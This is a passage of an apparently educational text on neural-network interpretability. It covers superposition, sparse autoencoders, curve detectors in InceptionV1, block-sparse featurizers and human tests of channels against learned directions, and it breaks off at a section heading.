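The next table gives the expected squared error, summed over five equally important features, for three arrangements. Each feature is independently 0 or 1. If an arrangement leaves a feature out, the bias supplies that feature's average value.

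| Chance that a feature is active | Two features on perpendicular directions | Four features in opposite pairs | Five features in a pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The best arrangement changes in the same order as in the trained networks. It also switches from pairs to the pentagon between 80% and 90% sparsity, as it did in those networks. This match is partly luck, because the features in the trained networks varied in importance and took values below 1.

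Training doesn't always reach the best arrangement. Chen and colleagues trained networks with six features and two dimensions on inputs that each had one active feature. The loss often stayed level and then dropped suddenly as the arrangement changed. In several of the runs they plot, the last change was from four stored features to five, although a hexagon that stores all six has a lower loss (0.048 against 0.069).

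### Two axes for five features

If feature 1 of the hand-made pentagon lies along the first axis, the two hidden channels respond to the features as follows:

| Channel | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.20 | 0.37 | −0.97 | −0.97 | 0.37 |
| Second | 0 | 1.14 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −1.14 |

The input that maximizes the first channel would turn on features 1, 2 and 5 together, and the input that maximizes the second would turn on features 2 and 3. Neither input would isolate a feature, and feature 4 wouldn't appear in either. Rotating the axes doesn't help. There are still only two axes for five features, and at most one feature can lie on an axis because no two of the five directions are perpendicular.

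This hidden layer has no ReLU, so its axes are arbitrary and a rotated pentagon works equally well. The example shows that a layer can have more features than channels, but it doesn't show how features line up with channels in a convolutional layer, where the axes aren't arbitrary because a ReLU acts on each channel separately. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues put ReLU neurons in the hidden layer and trained the network to output the absolute value of each feature. When the features were sparse, the network shared neurons among them, which let it handle more features than it could have with a separate circuit for each.

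### How many directions fit

At most n directions can be mutually perpendicular in n dimensions. Many more can fit if we allow the cosine of the angle between any two to lie between −ε and ε. If we choose N directions at random, each pair exceeds this limit with probability at most 2e^(−nε²/2). There are about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number over the limit is at most N²e^(−nε²/2). If that is less than 1, some choice of N directions has no such pair. At least e^(nε²/4) directions therefore fit, and for a fixed ε, doubling n squares this bound.

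For a layer with 512 channels, the count grows as follows:

| Largest overlap allowed | Smallest angle | Number of directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 512 |
| 0.03 | 88.3° | at most 948 |
| 0.3 | 72.5° | at least 100,000 |
| 0.4 | 66.4° | at least 780 million |

The figure of 948 comes from the Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues give as a lower limit on the largest overlap among a given number of directions. The gain is modest if the directions must stay almost perpendicular, but very large if they can overlap by 0.3, which is about how much neighbours in the pentagon overlap.

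Even if the directions fit in the space, overlap between them can make a feature hard to read. If 20 other features are active and each overlaps by 0.3 with the one we want, they could add as much as 6 to a reading that should be 1. The error is usually far smaller for random directions in 512 dimensions, because a typical overlap is only about 0.04 and positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. The 20 features would then typically add or subtract about 0.2.

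Estimates of the width a layer needs differ for the same reason. According to Shi and colleagues, the width must grow almost as fast as k² for one linear map to read every possible combination of k active features. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) requires only that the reading succeed with high probability for a given set of active features, and finds that a width proportional to k times the logarithm of the number of features is enough. Going from 10 to 20 active features would thus roughly quadruple the width in the first case and double it in the second.

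*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) likewise finds that a toy network must be wider before it represents all of its features when more of them are active at once on average. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that writing features as directions doesn't guarantee that each can be read with an inner product. The pentagon is an example, since reading its features also requires the ReLU. Even so, a layer can write and linearly read exponentially many features if few are active at a time.

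None of these calculations shows that a trained network uses this capacity. They depend on the number of dimensions and apply equally to a layer with random weights. A layer with 512 channels might represent ten features or ten thousand. Being able to read a feature also doesn't prove that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that in suitable random one-layer networks, a linear map can read off, for any two input features, whether both are present.

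### Three causes of a polysemantic channel

In superposition, features outnumber channels, so some channels must mix features. Channels can also mix features for other reasons, so a mixed channel such as unit 55 of mixed4e, which responds to cats, foxes and cars, does not prove superposition.

One is misalignment, where the layer has enough channels for its features but the features don't lie along the axes, as in the three-channel layer. The same may have happened in the AlexNet trained with batch normalization, which lost many of its concept detectors but hardly any accuracy.

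A neuron can also come to represent several features because of its random initial weights. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, studied a network much like the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but with at least as many hidden neurons as features. A penalty on the hidden activations favors putting a feature in one neuron over spreading it across several. The neuron that starts with the largest weight for a feature therefore tends to gain weight for it while the others lose weight. If the same neuron starts with the largest weight for two features, it may end up representing both.

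With n features and m neurons, the expected number of such accidents is about n²/4m. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1/m chance of starting out on the same neuron. In about half of these cases the two weights have opposite signs, so the final ReLU removes the interference and training does not push the features apart. For 256 features, the estimate is 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments with these sizes agreed well with the estimate.

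Each input in these experiments had only one active feature, so two features on the same neuron never interfered with each other. Accidental sharing might be rarer if features often occurred together. Lecomte and colleagues also found that noise in the neurons can cause such sharing without the penalty.

A list of what each channel responds to is not enough to tell these causes apart. The most direct evidence for superposition would be a single decoder that recovers more features than the layer has channels. Overlapping directions wouldn't be enough, since the three-channel layer has them too, and accidental sharing produces opposite vectors even when the layer has more than enough channels for its features. The number of directions that a sparse autoencoder returns wouldn't be enough either, because the researcher sets that number in advance and the method may split one feature into several.

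Retraining the network, or making it wider, would give indirect evidence about why two features share a channel. Features that share one by accident will probably not do so again after training from different random weights. Under superposition, the same pairs may recur, because which features share a direction depends partly on how often they occur together. A wider layer should reduce superposition once it has room for every feature, while accidental sharing should decline gradually, in inverse proportion to the width. Misalignment could persist at any width. But a wider network may also learn more features, so even a clear result would leave some doubt.

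Several causes of mixing can operate in the same layer, and Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained network. Some apparent mixing may also come from how researchers sort the inputs. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that when a language-model neuron responds to several concepts, the inputs that activate it may share a word form. For instance, a neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about money and in texts about rivers may be detecting the word itself.

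### Superposition in trained networks

Experiments reviewed by Shi and colleagues show how hard it is to establish superposition even in a small network. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 ReLU neurons to compute ReLU(x_i) for each of 100 sparse features. The network had a lower error than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, and they took this as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the set-up had mixed the features in the target output. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

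Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the task without the mixing. When trained with the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the others. It handled all 100 when trained with the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily. Each feature then used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's activation pattern onto the neurons of another, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. This is strong evidence of superposition across ReLU neurons, but only in a small network with an unusual loss.

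The evidence from large networks is less direct. Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that if a network stores many features in heavily overlapping directions, its loss should fall in inverse proportion to its width. In open-weight language models, the loss fell roughly as width to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and examined only the final layer, which converts activations into predictions of the next token. The result therefore provides little evidence about how intermediate layers represent features.

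Superposition might also help explain *adversarial examples*, slightly altered inputs that cause a network to make large mistakes. If many directions overlap, small changes to many features can add up to a large error in one reading. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, vulnerability to such changes more than tripled as superposition formed. Stevinson and colleagues (2026) varied the width of a small classifier and found that none of 1,000 attacks succeeded when it had one dimension per class. Shi and colleagues conclude that superposition can cause this vulnerability, but that nobody has shown how much of it superposition causes in ordinary deep networks.

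Tests of this in larger networks have given conflicting results. Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust ResNet18 classifiers more accurately, which is consistent with less superposition. Bereska and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of features from how evenly activity was spread over a sparse autoencoder's directions, and found that this number could rise as robustness improved. Both measures depend on how well the autoencoder recovered the features, so neither counts them directly.

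## Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Elhage and colleagues knew which features their toy networks stored because they had chosen them. Nobody has a list of the features a trained network stores, but curves partly make up for this because we can draw a curve, rotate it by a known angle and record how a layer responds. Claims about curve features are therefore easier to test than claims about fur or cars. Since 2020, researchers have described the curve features of InceptionV1 first as single channels, then as directions found by a sparse autoencoder, and most recently as a single subspace that covers every orientation.

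### Ten channels that respond to curves

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studies ten channels in mixed3b, an early layer, each of which responds most strongly to curves of one orientation. It claims that these channels respond to the curve itself, not to something that usually accompanies it, and that they still respond when size, colour or texture changes. It also claims that they have no meaningful second function and that together they span all orientations.

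Every feature visualization of the channels showed a curve, even with a diversity term. To see weaker responses too, Cammarata and colleagues sampled photographs from the whole activation range of channel 379, which fires in 11% of cases. Curves like the one in its feature visualization activated it most strongly, and flatter or slightly rotated curves activated it more weakly. Before the ReLU, straight lines gave values near zero, and curves rotated by more than 45° gave the most negative values.

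Cammarata then sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing their activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves of an opposing orientation and unrelated images. Strong activations are rare, so the team weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the channel's average output.

Cammarata and colleagues attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and noisy images rather than to a second function of the channel. To check, they multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight, which shows what contributed to the channel's value before the ReLU. Many photographs labelled as unrelated turned out to contain faint curves. The same check gave evidence against the channel being a clock detector, even though clocks are common among its top photographs.

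The orientation and radius of curves in photographs aren't known, so the team also drew curves and varied both. Some of these drawings raised a channel's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The response did not depend on colour or on whether the shape was filled in. Sharp corners activated the channels less than curves did, and the response grew as the corners became rounder, so the channels don't simply respond to any edge with the right orientation. But barely visible changes in a drawing sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations.

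A *radial tuning plot* summarizes these measurements. The angle around the plot is the orientation of the curve, and the distance from the centre is the activation. A channel that responds to a narrow range of orientations forms a petal, while one that responds equally to all orientations would form a ring. The ten channels make ten petals, with two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. These gaps seem to conflict with the claim that the channels span all orientations. Part of the explanation is that the layer also has "double curve" channels, which respond to two orientations and help fill the gaps.

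The weights provide further evidence. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, worked out how the network builds its curve channels from earlier ones, then built a network by hand on the same principles. Its curve channels responded to drawn curves roughly as the learned ones do, over a range of sizes and orientations. Few other channels have been tested with photographs, drawings and a reconstruction from the weights. The results for these ten largely agree, which is a strong case for interpreting each of them individually.

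This case covers ten channels that researchers had singled out, though, and it took them months to make. Other channels in the network also detect curves, across four consecutive layers. The curve channels of mixed3a, one layer earlier, also respond weakly to curves turned by 180°. In mixed4a, one layer later, channel 406 responds to photographs of the tops of cups and pans viewed at an angle, though without those photographs it looks like a curve detector with odd secondary responses.

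### How a sparse autoencoder works

The gaps in the radial plot could mean that the layer responds poorly to curves at those orientations, or that it represents them with combinations of channels. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for such combinations in the network's first five layers. An SAE approximates each activation vector x by

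x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

where the d_i are learned directions, f_i(x) is the strength of direction i, and b is a constant vector. Unlike Net2Vec, it needs no labels. It has three parts and a training objective:

1. The *encoder* computes each strength from the channels as f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · x + c_i). The vector e_i is a reading vector, and the constant c_i lets the encoder ignore weak matches.
2. A *sparsity* constraint keeps most of the strengths at zero for any one activation vector. In Gorton's SAEs, it is a penalty on the strengths.
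3. The *decoder* multiplies each d_i by its strength and adds up the results to give the reconstruction x̂. The d_i are writing directions, and there can be more of them than channels, so an SAE can look for features in superposition.
4. The *loss* combines the reconstruction error with the penalty:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

A larger λ increases the penalty for using many directions at once. The factor ‖d_i‖, the length of the direction, prevents training from avoiding the penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction long.

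In the three-channel layer, a cat of strength 1 gives x = (0.71, 0.71, 0). If the learned directions are the three channel axes, the strengths are 0.71, 0.71 and 0, and the penalty is 1.41λ. If they are the writing directions of cat, car and tree, the only nonzero strength is 1, and the penalty is λ. Both sets reconstruct x exactly, but the penalty is lower for the concept directions.

The penalty can also favour directions that are not concepts. If a cat and a car appear together, each with strength 1, x is (1.41, 0.71, 0.71), which has length 1.73. The penalty is 2λ if the SAE uses the separate cat and car directions, but only 1.73λ if it uses a single direction for "cat with car". If the pair is common and the SAE has an unused direction, it can lower its loss by learning this combination, even if nothing in the network uses the combination as a single feature.

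### Curve directions that no channel covers

InceptionV1 computes mixed3b in parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and the layer's curve channels are concentrated in the branch with 5×5 filters. Gorton therefore trained the SAE for mixed3b on that branch alone. The branch has 96 channels, and the SAE had 768 directions, eight times as many. In the other four layers, the ratio was between two and eight. Training used about 5 billion activation vectors, counting repeats, taken from ten positions in each ImageNet image. Positions with stronger activations were more likely to be chosen.

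Gorton then tested the layer with the same kind of drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used. Some of the SAE's directions had nearly the same tuning as known curve channels. Others were tuned to orientations that no single-curve channel covered. Looking at a picture of every channel in mixed3b would not reveal these detectors, because none of them is a channel.

This is better evidence than a set of similar-looking top-activating images, because the drawings have known orientations and the new directions passed the same test that supported the original ten. For other features, Gorton looked at photographs from ten activation ranges to guard against the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

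The double-curve channels probably supply some of the information in the gaps. Gorton's SAE split one of them, channel 359, mainly into three directions: one for each of its two curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a larger λ. In those, the double-curve direction was weaker and the two single-curve directions were stronger.

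That supports the suspicion, but it also shows that what an SAE finds depends on λ. A large enough penalty would suppress real features too, so we can't tell from the trend alone which λ gives the network's own features.

Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples without trying to show how typical they are. The drawn curves show what makes a direction respond, but not whether mixed4a uses that direction. One could test this by removing one of the new directions and measuring the effect on later layers, much as Zhou, Sun and colleagues did with single channels.

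Restricting the SAE to one branch was also partly a mistake. Gorton had expected each feature to stay within the branch whose filters suited it best, but many features of an SAE trained on all of mixed3b seem to be spread over several branches. Even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, so the restriction affects them less than most, but the SAE for the 5×5 branch may still have captured only part of each one.

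*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* therefore covers whole layers. Its SAEs have 16 directions per channel. Instead of using the penalty, they keep the 32 largest strengths for each activation vector and set the rest to zero. In mixed4d, features for parts of animals had roughly 40% to 60% of their weight in the 5×5 branch, so a branch can specialize in a kind of feature even when much of those features' weight is in other branches.

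### Why orientation needs two dimensions

If the SAE can find a curve detector between two channels, a larger SAE might find another between that detector and its neighbour. It is then unclear how many curve detectors the layer has, or whether they are separate features.

Suppose a layer represents the orientation θ of a curve in the simplest possible way, as

h(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ)

As θ goes from 0° to 360°, h travels once around a circle. A single number that varies continuously with θ could not identify every angle uniquely, because it must return to its starting value after a full turn and so takes each value between its minimum and maximum at least twice. For example, cos θ is 0.5 at both 60° and 300°. The second coordinate, sin θ, distinguishes these angles because it is 0.87 at 60° and −0.87 at 300°.

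These two coordinates are also enough to build a detector for any orientation. For a direction at angle φ,

(cos φ, sin φ) · h(θ) = cos φ cos θ + sin φ sin θ = cos(θ − φ)

which is highest when θ = φ. There is a detector for 10°, another for 10.5°, and so on without end. None of them has a better claim than the others to be the feature, and adding more of them adds no information.

An SAE would still benefit from having more directions. Suppose it has n directions spaced evenly around the circle. If only one can be active at a time, the SAE can't exactly reconstruct orientations that fall between them. Allowing two neighbours to be active makes the reconstruction exact, but their strengths usually add up to more than 1, and the sparsity penalty increases with that sum.

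| Number of directions | Average squared error with one active | Average sum of strengths with two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 1.27 |
| 10 | 3.2% | 1.03 |
| 20 | 0.8% | 1.008 |
| 40 | 0.2% | 1.002 |

Both measures keep improving as n grows, but the error never reaches 0 and the sum never reaches 1. The number of curve detectors that such an SAE returns therefore depends on how many directions are available for them, even though the layer always has the same two dimensions. A finite list of detectors samples a continuous range of orientations, and the exact orientation can still be recovered from the relative strengths of two neighbouring detectors.

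In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested how SAEs represent continuous variables, using data whose structure was known. They use *manifold* to mean a curved, low-dimensional shape that the activations for one concept lie on, such as the circle above. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space, made each data point by adding points from a few of them, and trained SAEs with 512 directions on this data.

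The result depended on how many directions the SAE could use at once. With a limit near four, a small group of directions tended to span each shape's subspace. Unrelated shapes shared directions when the limit was lower, while a higher limit produced many redundant, less specific directions for each shape. The data came from the same process every time, so the sparsity limit caused these differences.

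Bhalla and colleagues also trained SAEs of five designs on a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and none represented variables such as the day of the week or the year with a compact group of directions. They argue that this may explain why training an SAE twice on the same activations can produce different directions, since many sets of detectors cover a circle equally well. Training SAEs from different random weights could test this idea directly on the curve detectors. If the detectors' orientations differed between SAEs, but each set covered the full circle, the particular orientations would be a product of the method.

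An alternative is to build rotation into the training. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, ran mixed3b on 32 versions of each image: 16 rotations and their mirror images. The encoder receives only the original image's activations, but the decoder must reconstruct the activations for all 32 versions. Each learned feature includes a prediction of how the layer would respond if the image were rotated or reflected.

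The features fell into families, such as curves, that largely matched the ones researchers had proposed by hand. This is partly due to the similarity measure, which uses whichever rotation or reflection makes two features match best, so rotated copies of one detector count as nearly identical. Each feature's behavior under rotation is more informative, because the training did not specify it. The curve features matched themselves only after a 360° rotation, whereas a line feature did so after 180°, as we would expect from their shapes.

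### One block for every orientation

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, a paper from June 2026, argue that the channels and the SAE's directions both break up one continuous representation of orientation. They replace the single directions of an SAE with *blocks*, each made up of several directions that span a subspace. Their *block-sparse featurizers* come in three versions. The one that recovered the curves works as follows:

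1. Each block g has b unit vectors at right angles to one another. The method takes the inner product of the activation vector with each of them, and scales the results to give a list of b numbers, z_g. There is no ReLU, so these numbers can be negative.
2. It computes the length of each list, ‖z_g‖, which measures how strongly the block as a whole is present.
3. It keeps the few blocks with the greatest lengths and sets the others to zero.
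4. It multiplies the b vectors of each remaining block by their numbers in z_g, and adds up the results to reconstruct the activation vector.

Training adjusts the vectors to reduce the reconstruction error. If a block with b = 2 covers the plane of the circle above, then z_g = (cos θ, sin θ) before scaling. The length of z_g is 1 for every θ, so the block is equally active at all orientations, and the two numbers in z_g give the orientation. An ordinary SAE's strengths cannot be negative, so it needs at least three directions to cover the same plane.

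The length depends only on the subspace, not on which perpendicular vectors span it. For example, rotating the two vectors by 30° within the plane changes the numbers in z_g but not the length or the reconstruction. The feature is therefore the subspace, and no single direction in it is special. No single image shows the whole feature either. For a block in DINOv3, another vision model, Fel and colleagues made a series of images along a path through the subspace, and the images changed gradually from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets.

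Fel and colleagues allowed each block 16 dimensions in InceptionV1. A single block was active for drawn curves of every orientation, and its activation formed one connected region on the radial plot instead of separate petals.

To find out how the block represents orientation, they split its contribution to the reconstruction, m(θ), into *harmonics*:

m(θ) = m₀ + Σ_ω (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ)

Here m₀, a_ω and b_ω are vectors, and ω takes the values 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first harmonic goes around a loop once as the curve makes a full turn, like the circle above. The second goes around twice, so turning the curve by 180° leaves this harmonic unchanged. The third repeats every 120°. These three made up 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

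The higher harmonics allow finer distinctions between orientations. A linear reading of the first harmonic alone has the form cos(θ − φ) and falls to half its peak 60° away from the preferred orientation. A reading that weights the first three harmonics equally falls to half its peak about 28° away.

Any closed curve can be written as a sum of harmonics, so Fel and colleagues checked that the higher harmonics were not just noise. They kept the first harmonic of the layer's response, replaced everything else with random noise of the same total variance, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics almost disappeared.

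| Share of variance in harmonic | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer's response to drawn curves | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Response recovered by the block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| First harmonic plus noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Separate detectors with bell-shaped tuning | 43.4% | 30.1% | 16.4% | 7.0% |

The last row comes from a simple calculation that does not assume a unified representation of orientation. It assumes that the layer has several separate curve detectors, and that each detector's response falls off around its preferred orientation along a normal curve with a standard deviation of 20°, a width chosen to match the data. Cammarata and colleagues describe the tuning of the curve channels as roughly this shape. A narrow bump contains higher harmonics, just as a short click contains many frequencies. Moving the bump to another orientation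 doesn't change each harmonic's share, so the result is the same for any number of detectors.

These shares are close to the ones in the layer's response. The noise test shows that the higher harmonics are real, but we would expect them from separate detectors with narrow tuning. We therefore can't use them to determine whether the network has one continuous feature or several overlapping ones.

Fel and colleagues go further and say that the curve channels read from the continuous representation, and that some channels repeat after 180° because they read from its second harmonic. Within a single layer, however, the computation runs in the opposite order. The network computes each channel from the previous layer with its own weights and its own ReLU, and the method then computes the block from the channels. A channel in a later layer could read from a harmonic, but showing that would require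 examining its weights.

### What the block model assumes

Fel and colleagues don't claim that real activations match their model exactly. They treat it as a hypothesis in which each activation vector is a sum of a few points, each from a manifold within its own low-dimensional subspace, plus noise. If we also assume that each block is active independently with the same probability, and that its position is equally likely to be anywhere within a ball, the most probable explanation of x minimizes

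½ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

This derivation shows that blocks are the right tool if the hypothesis is true, but it isn't evidence for the hypothesis. Fel and colleagues use the same argument in reverse to explain the SAE's curve detectors. If a method counts single directions and can use only a few at a time, it will cover a continuous feature with many directions.

The block method is also biased, because it counts a block once no matter how many of its dimensions are in use. In the three-channel layer, a patch with a cat and a car would use two blocks if each concept had its own, but only one if they shared a block. Grouping concepts that often occur together can therefore lower the count, even if the concepts are not aspects of one continuous variable.

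A block with 16 dimensions has room for all ten curve channels and six more directions. Neighbouring curve channels also respond to some of the same curves, so there is an advantage to putting them in one block. Training could still have spread them over several blocks, so finding them together gives the prediction some support. But ten separate, overlapping detectors might also have ended up in one block. A stricter test would limit the blocks to six dimensions, enough for the first three harmonics, and check whether one block still covered every orientation.

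Fel and colleagues do have evidence from other settings. On artificial data with known manifolds, the best-matching block recovered an average of 93% to 97% of each manifold's variance, while a comparable group of SAE directions recovered about 53%. But they generated the data according to their own hypothesis, so this shows that the method works when the hypothesis is true.

The results from DINOv3 are more independent. Fel and colleagues calculated how many bits were needed to describe the model's activations to a given accuracy. In the version used for the curves, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. In another version, the best size was between one and three, so single directions sometimes did as well as any block. Blocks with up to 16 dimensions available used only about three on average, which suggests the method doesn't automatically use every dimension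 available.

They also intervened in SDXL, an image-generation model. They prompted it for a pretzel and held the pretzel block at different positions during four steps of generation. Different positions produced different kinds of pretzel, and nearby positions produced similar ones. Fel and colleagues describe everything before this experiment, including the work on curves, as purely statistical.

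A similar intervention in InceptionV1 would be useful, but it might not distinguish between the three descriptions. We could show the network a curve at 20°, replace the curve part of the activation vector with the pattern for 40°, and see whether later layers respond as they do to a real curve at 40°. If they did, the pattern would be enough to represent orientation. But we could write the same pattern as ten channel values, as a few SAE strengths or as one point in a block, so all three descriptions would predict the same outcome.

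Comparing copies of InceptionV1 trained from different random weights might tell us more. If every copy had curve channels at the same ten orientations, we would need to explain why, and a description in terms of one continuous variable would not do that. If the preferred orientations differed between copies but the subspace as a whole responded in the same way, the particular ten orientations would look like an accident of training, and the subspace would be the better candidate for the feature.

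## Human tests of channels against learned directions

Researchers can't draw most features as precisely as they can draw curves, so they have asked people, or software that stands in for people, whether the images that activate a direction have something in common. If learned directions pass this test more often than channels do, that suggests that inspecting channels one at a time describes the layer poorly.

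### A matched direction for each channel

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues made this comparison in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised March 2026), using three online experiments with 481 participants and 16,835 responses. They took 80 channels from 43 layers of ResNet50 and 80 from 11 layers of the older VGG16. Both networks are ImageNet classifiers.

For each channel, they used non-negative matrix factorization to find one learned direction in the same layer:

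1. They took the 300 images that activated the channel most.
2. They factorized the whole layer's activations for these images, which gave ten directions and the strength of each direction in each image.
3. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten across the 300 images.
4. They ranked 2,900 images by their activation along this direction. These were the 2,500 images that activated the original channel most and the 400 that activated it least.

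Suppose a channel responds to both cats and cars, and its top 300 images include more cats than cars. Other channels in the layer respond differently to cats and cars, so the factorization can give each its own direction, and step 3 would probably choose the cat direction. A participant tested on the channel then sees cats and cars, while one tested on the matched direction sees only cats.

Colin and colleagues chose directions by frequency because a random choice could have picked one that captured only noise. They didn't choose by importance to the network's output because they hadn't selected the channels that way, so doing so would have favoured the learned directions.

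Participants took the two-choice test that Borowski and colleagues had devised, with photographs as reference images. Each participant saw only channels or only learned directions and completed 40 trials. After removing people who failed the practice or attention checks, Colin and colleagues analysed 392 participants.

| Experiment | Network | Contrast images matched by category | Channels | Learned directions |
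|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant. Assuming participants in Experiment II either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 52% of trials with channels and 70% of trials with learned directions.

Experiment II addressed a flaw in Experiment I. In one trial, the images that activated the channel least showed monkeys, so a participant could choose correctly between the two candidates by rejecting the monkey, without knowing what the channel detects. To prevent this, Colin and colleagues looked up the ImageNet labels of the strongly activating images and searched the 400 least activating ones for nine with the same labels. If they found too few, they used a broader category, such as dogs instead of a particular breed. This worked for all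 units except one, which they dropped.

The gap between channels and learned directions grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points with this control. Part of the increase may be chance, because different people took part in each experiment. But it makes sense that contrasting images of similar objects would help people find a pattern if there is a single one to find. Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and judged that the control had only partly removed the problem.

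The paper also reports that the advantage of learned directions grows with depth, but it gives correlations between accuracy and depth instead of accuracies for each layer. For learned directions, the correlation was significant in both networks (0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16). For channels, it was 0.09 in ResNet50 and 0.24 in VGG16, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. The claim depends on the difference between the correlations for directions and channels, so the evidence is weaker than these significance results suggest. If we treat the channels and directions as independent samples, the difference is about 1.7 standard errors in ResNet50 and 1.0 in VGG16, so it could be due to chance in either network.

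The experiments show that a channel's top images are usually harder to interpret than those of a matched direction, but they don't show that the layer lacks a channel for what the direction represents. Another channel might respond to cats alone. Testing this would require comparing each direction with its best-matching channel, much as Fong and Vedaldi did for labelled concepts. The experiments also leave out the other nine directions from each factorization, and Colin and colleagues recommend that future work test directions learned from a whole layer's activations.

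### Why channels hid a difference between two networks

In Experiments II and III, participants did about equally well with the channels of ResNet50 (76.2%) and VGG16 (77.1%). With learned directions, they did better on ResNet50 (85.1%) than on VGG16 (81.5%). Someone who tested only channels would have concluded that the two networks were equally easy to interpret. In 2024, VGG16 had scored slightly higher than ResNet50 on an automated version of the test.

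Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 spreads its features over more channels, so that its channels are a worse guide to them. To measure this, they calculated an *axis-alignment score* for each learned direction d in a layer with p channels:

H(d) = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

Here ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the direction's entries, which are never negative, and ‖d‖₂ is its length. The score is 1 if the direction lies along a channel and 0 if it has equal weight on every channel. In the three-channel layer, the writing direction of cat is (1,1,0)/√2, so the ratio ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂ is 1.41 and the score is (1.73 − 1.41)/(1.73 − 1) = 0.43.

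The average score was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer with 512 channels, a direction with equal weight on 195 of them would score 0.40, and one with equal weight on 166 would score 0.45. The learned directions have unequal weights, but the scores suggest that the typical one in both networks is far from any single channel.

This fits the explanation. Colin and colleagues also conclude that ResNet50 has more superposition, but the score can't establish that. The three-channel layer has as many channels as features, and it scores 0.43 only because its features aren't aligned with the axes. The score also depends on the layer's width, which differs between the two networks. A direction spread equally over ten channels scores 0.69 in a layer with 64 channels and 0.90 in one with 512. With only two networks, we also can't tell whether the difference in alignment caused the difference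 in accuracy.

### Directions from clusters of activations

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, by Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, replaces human participants with a measure of image similarity because human experiments are expensive. Its *interpretability index* for a direction is the average similarity between pairs of the five images that activate the direction most. The measure, LPIPS, compares how two images activate another trained network.

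They checked LPIPS against human choices from an earlier two-choice experiment. It predicted these choices moderately well in the early layers of a ResNet50, scoring up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and less well in later layers. They therefore concentrated on an early layer with 256 channels, in a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

They found directions with *k-means clustering*, which assigns each activation vector to the group with the nearest average, recalculates the averages, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Each group's average serves as a direction. These directions had a higher index than the channels, and the result was about the same with 128, 256 or 512 groups.

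Klindt and colleagues also ran the two-choice test with a program that picked the candidate most similar to any of the nine reference images. The cluster directions beat the channels whether the program measured similarity by colour, LPIPS or class label, and also when the images came from the middle of the activation range. The improvement was largest for colour and smallest for class labels. In this layer, clustering therefore mostly improved how images were grouped by colour, and less how they were grouped by the kind of object they showed.

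Simply adding two channels sometimes helped too. Most sums had a lower index than the better of the two channels, but a good fraction had a higher one. Channels with a high index gained the least, as we would expect if their top images already had a lot in common.

K-means clustering also gave a higher index than principal components, non-negative matrix factorization and a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is a reason to be cautious about the index. K-means puts each image in exactly one group, so it can't describe an image as a cat plus a car. If the layer represents images as sums of features, a method that can find those features should have an advantage. The success of k-means suggests that the index depends more on grouping similar images together than on finding the features they contain.

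### Coherent images by construction

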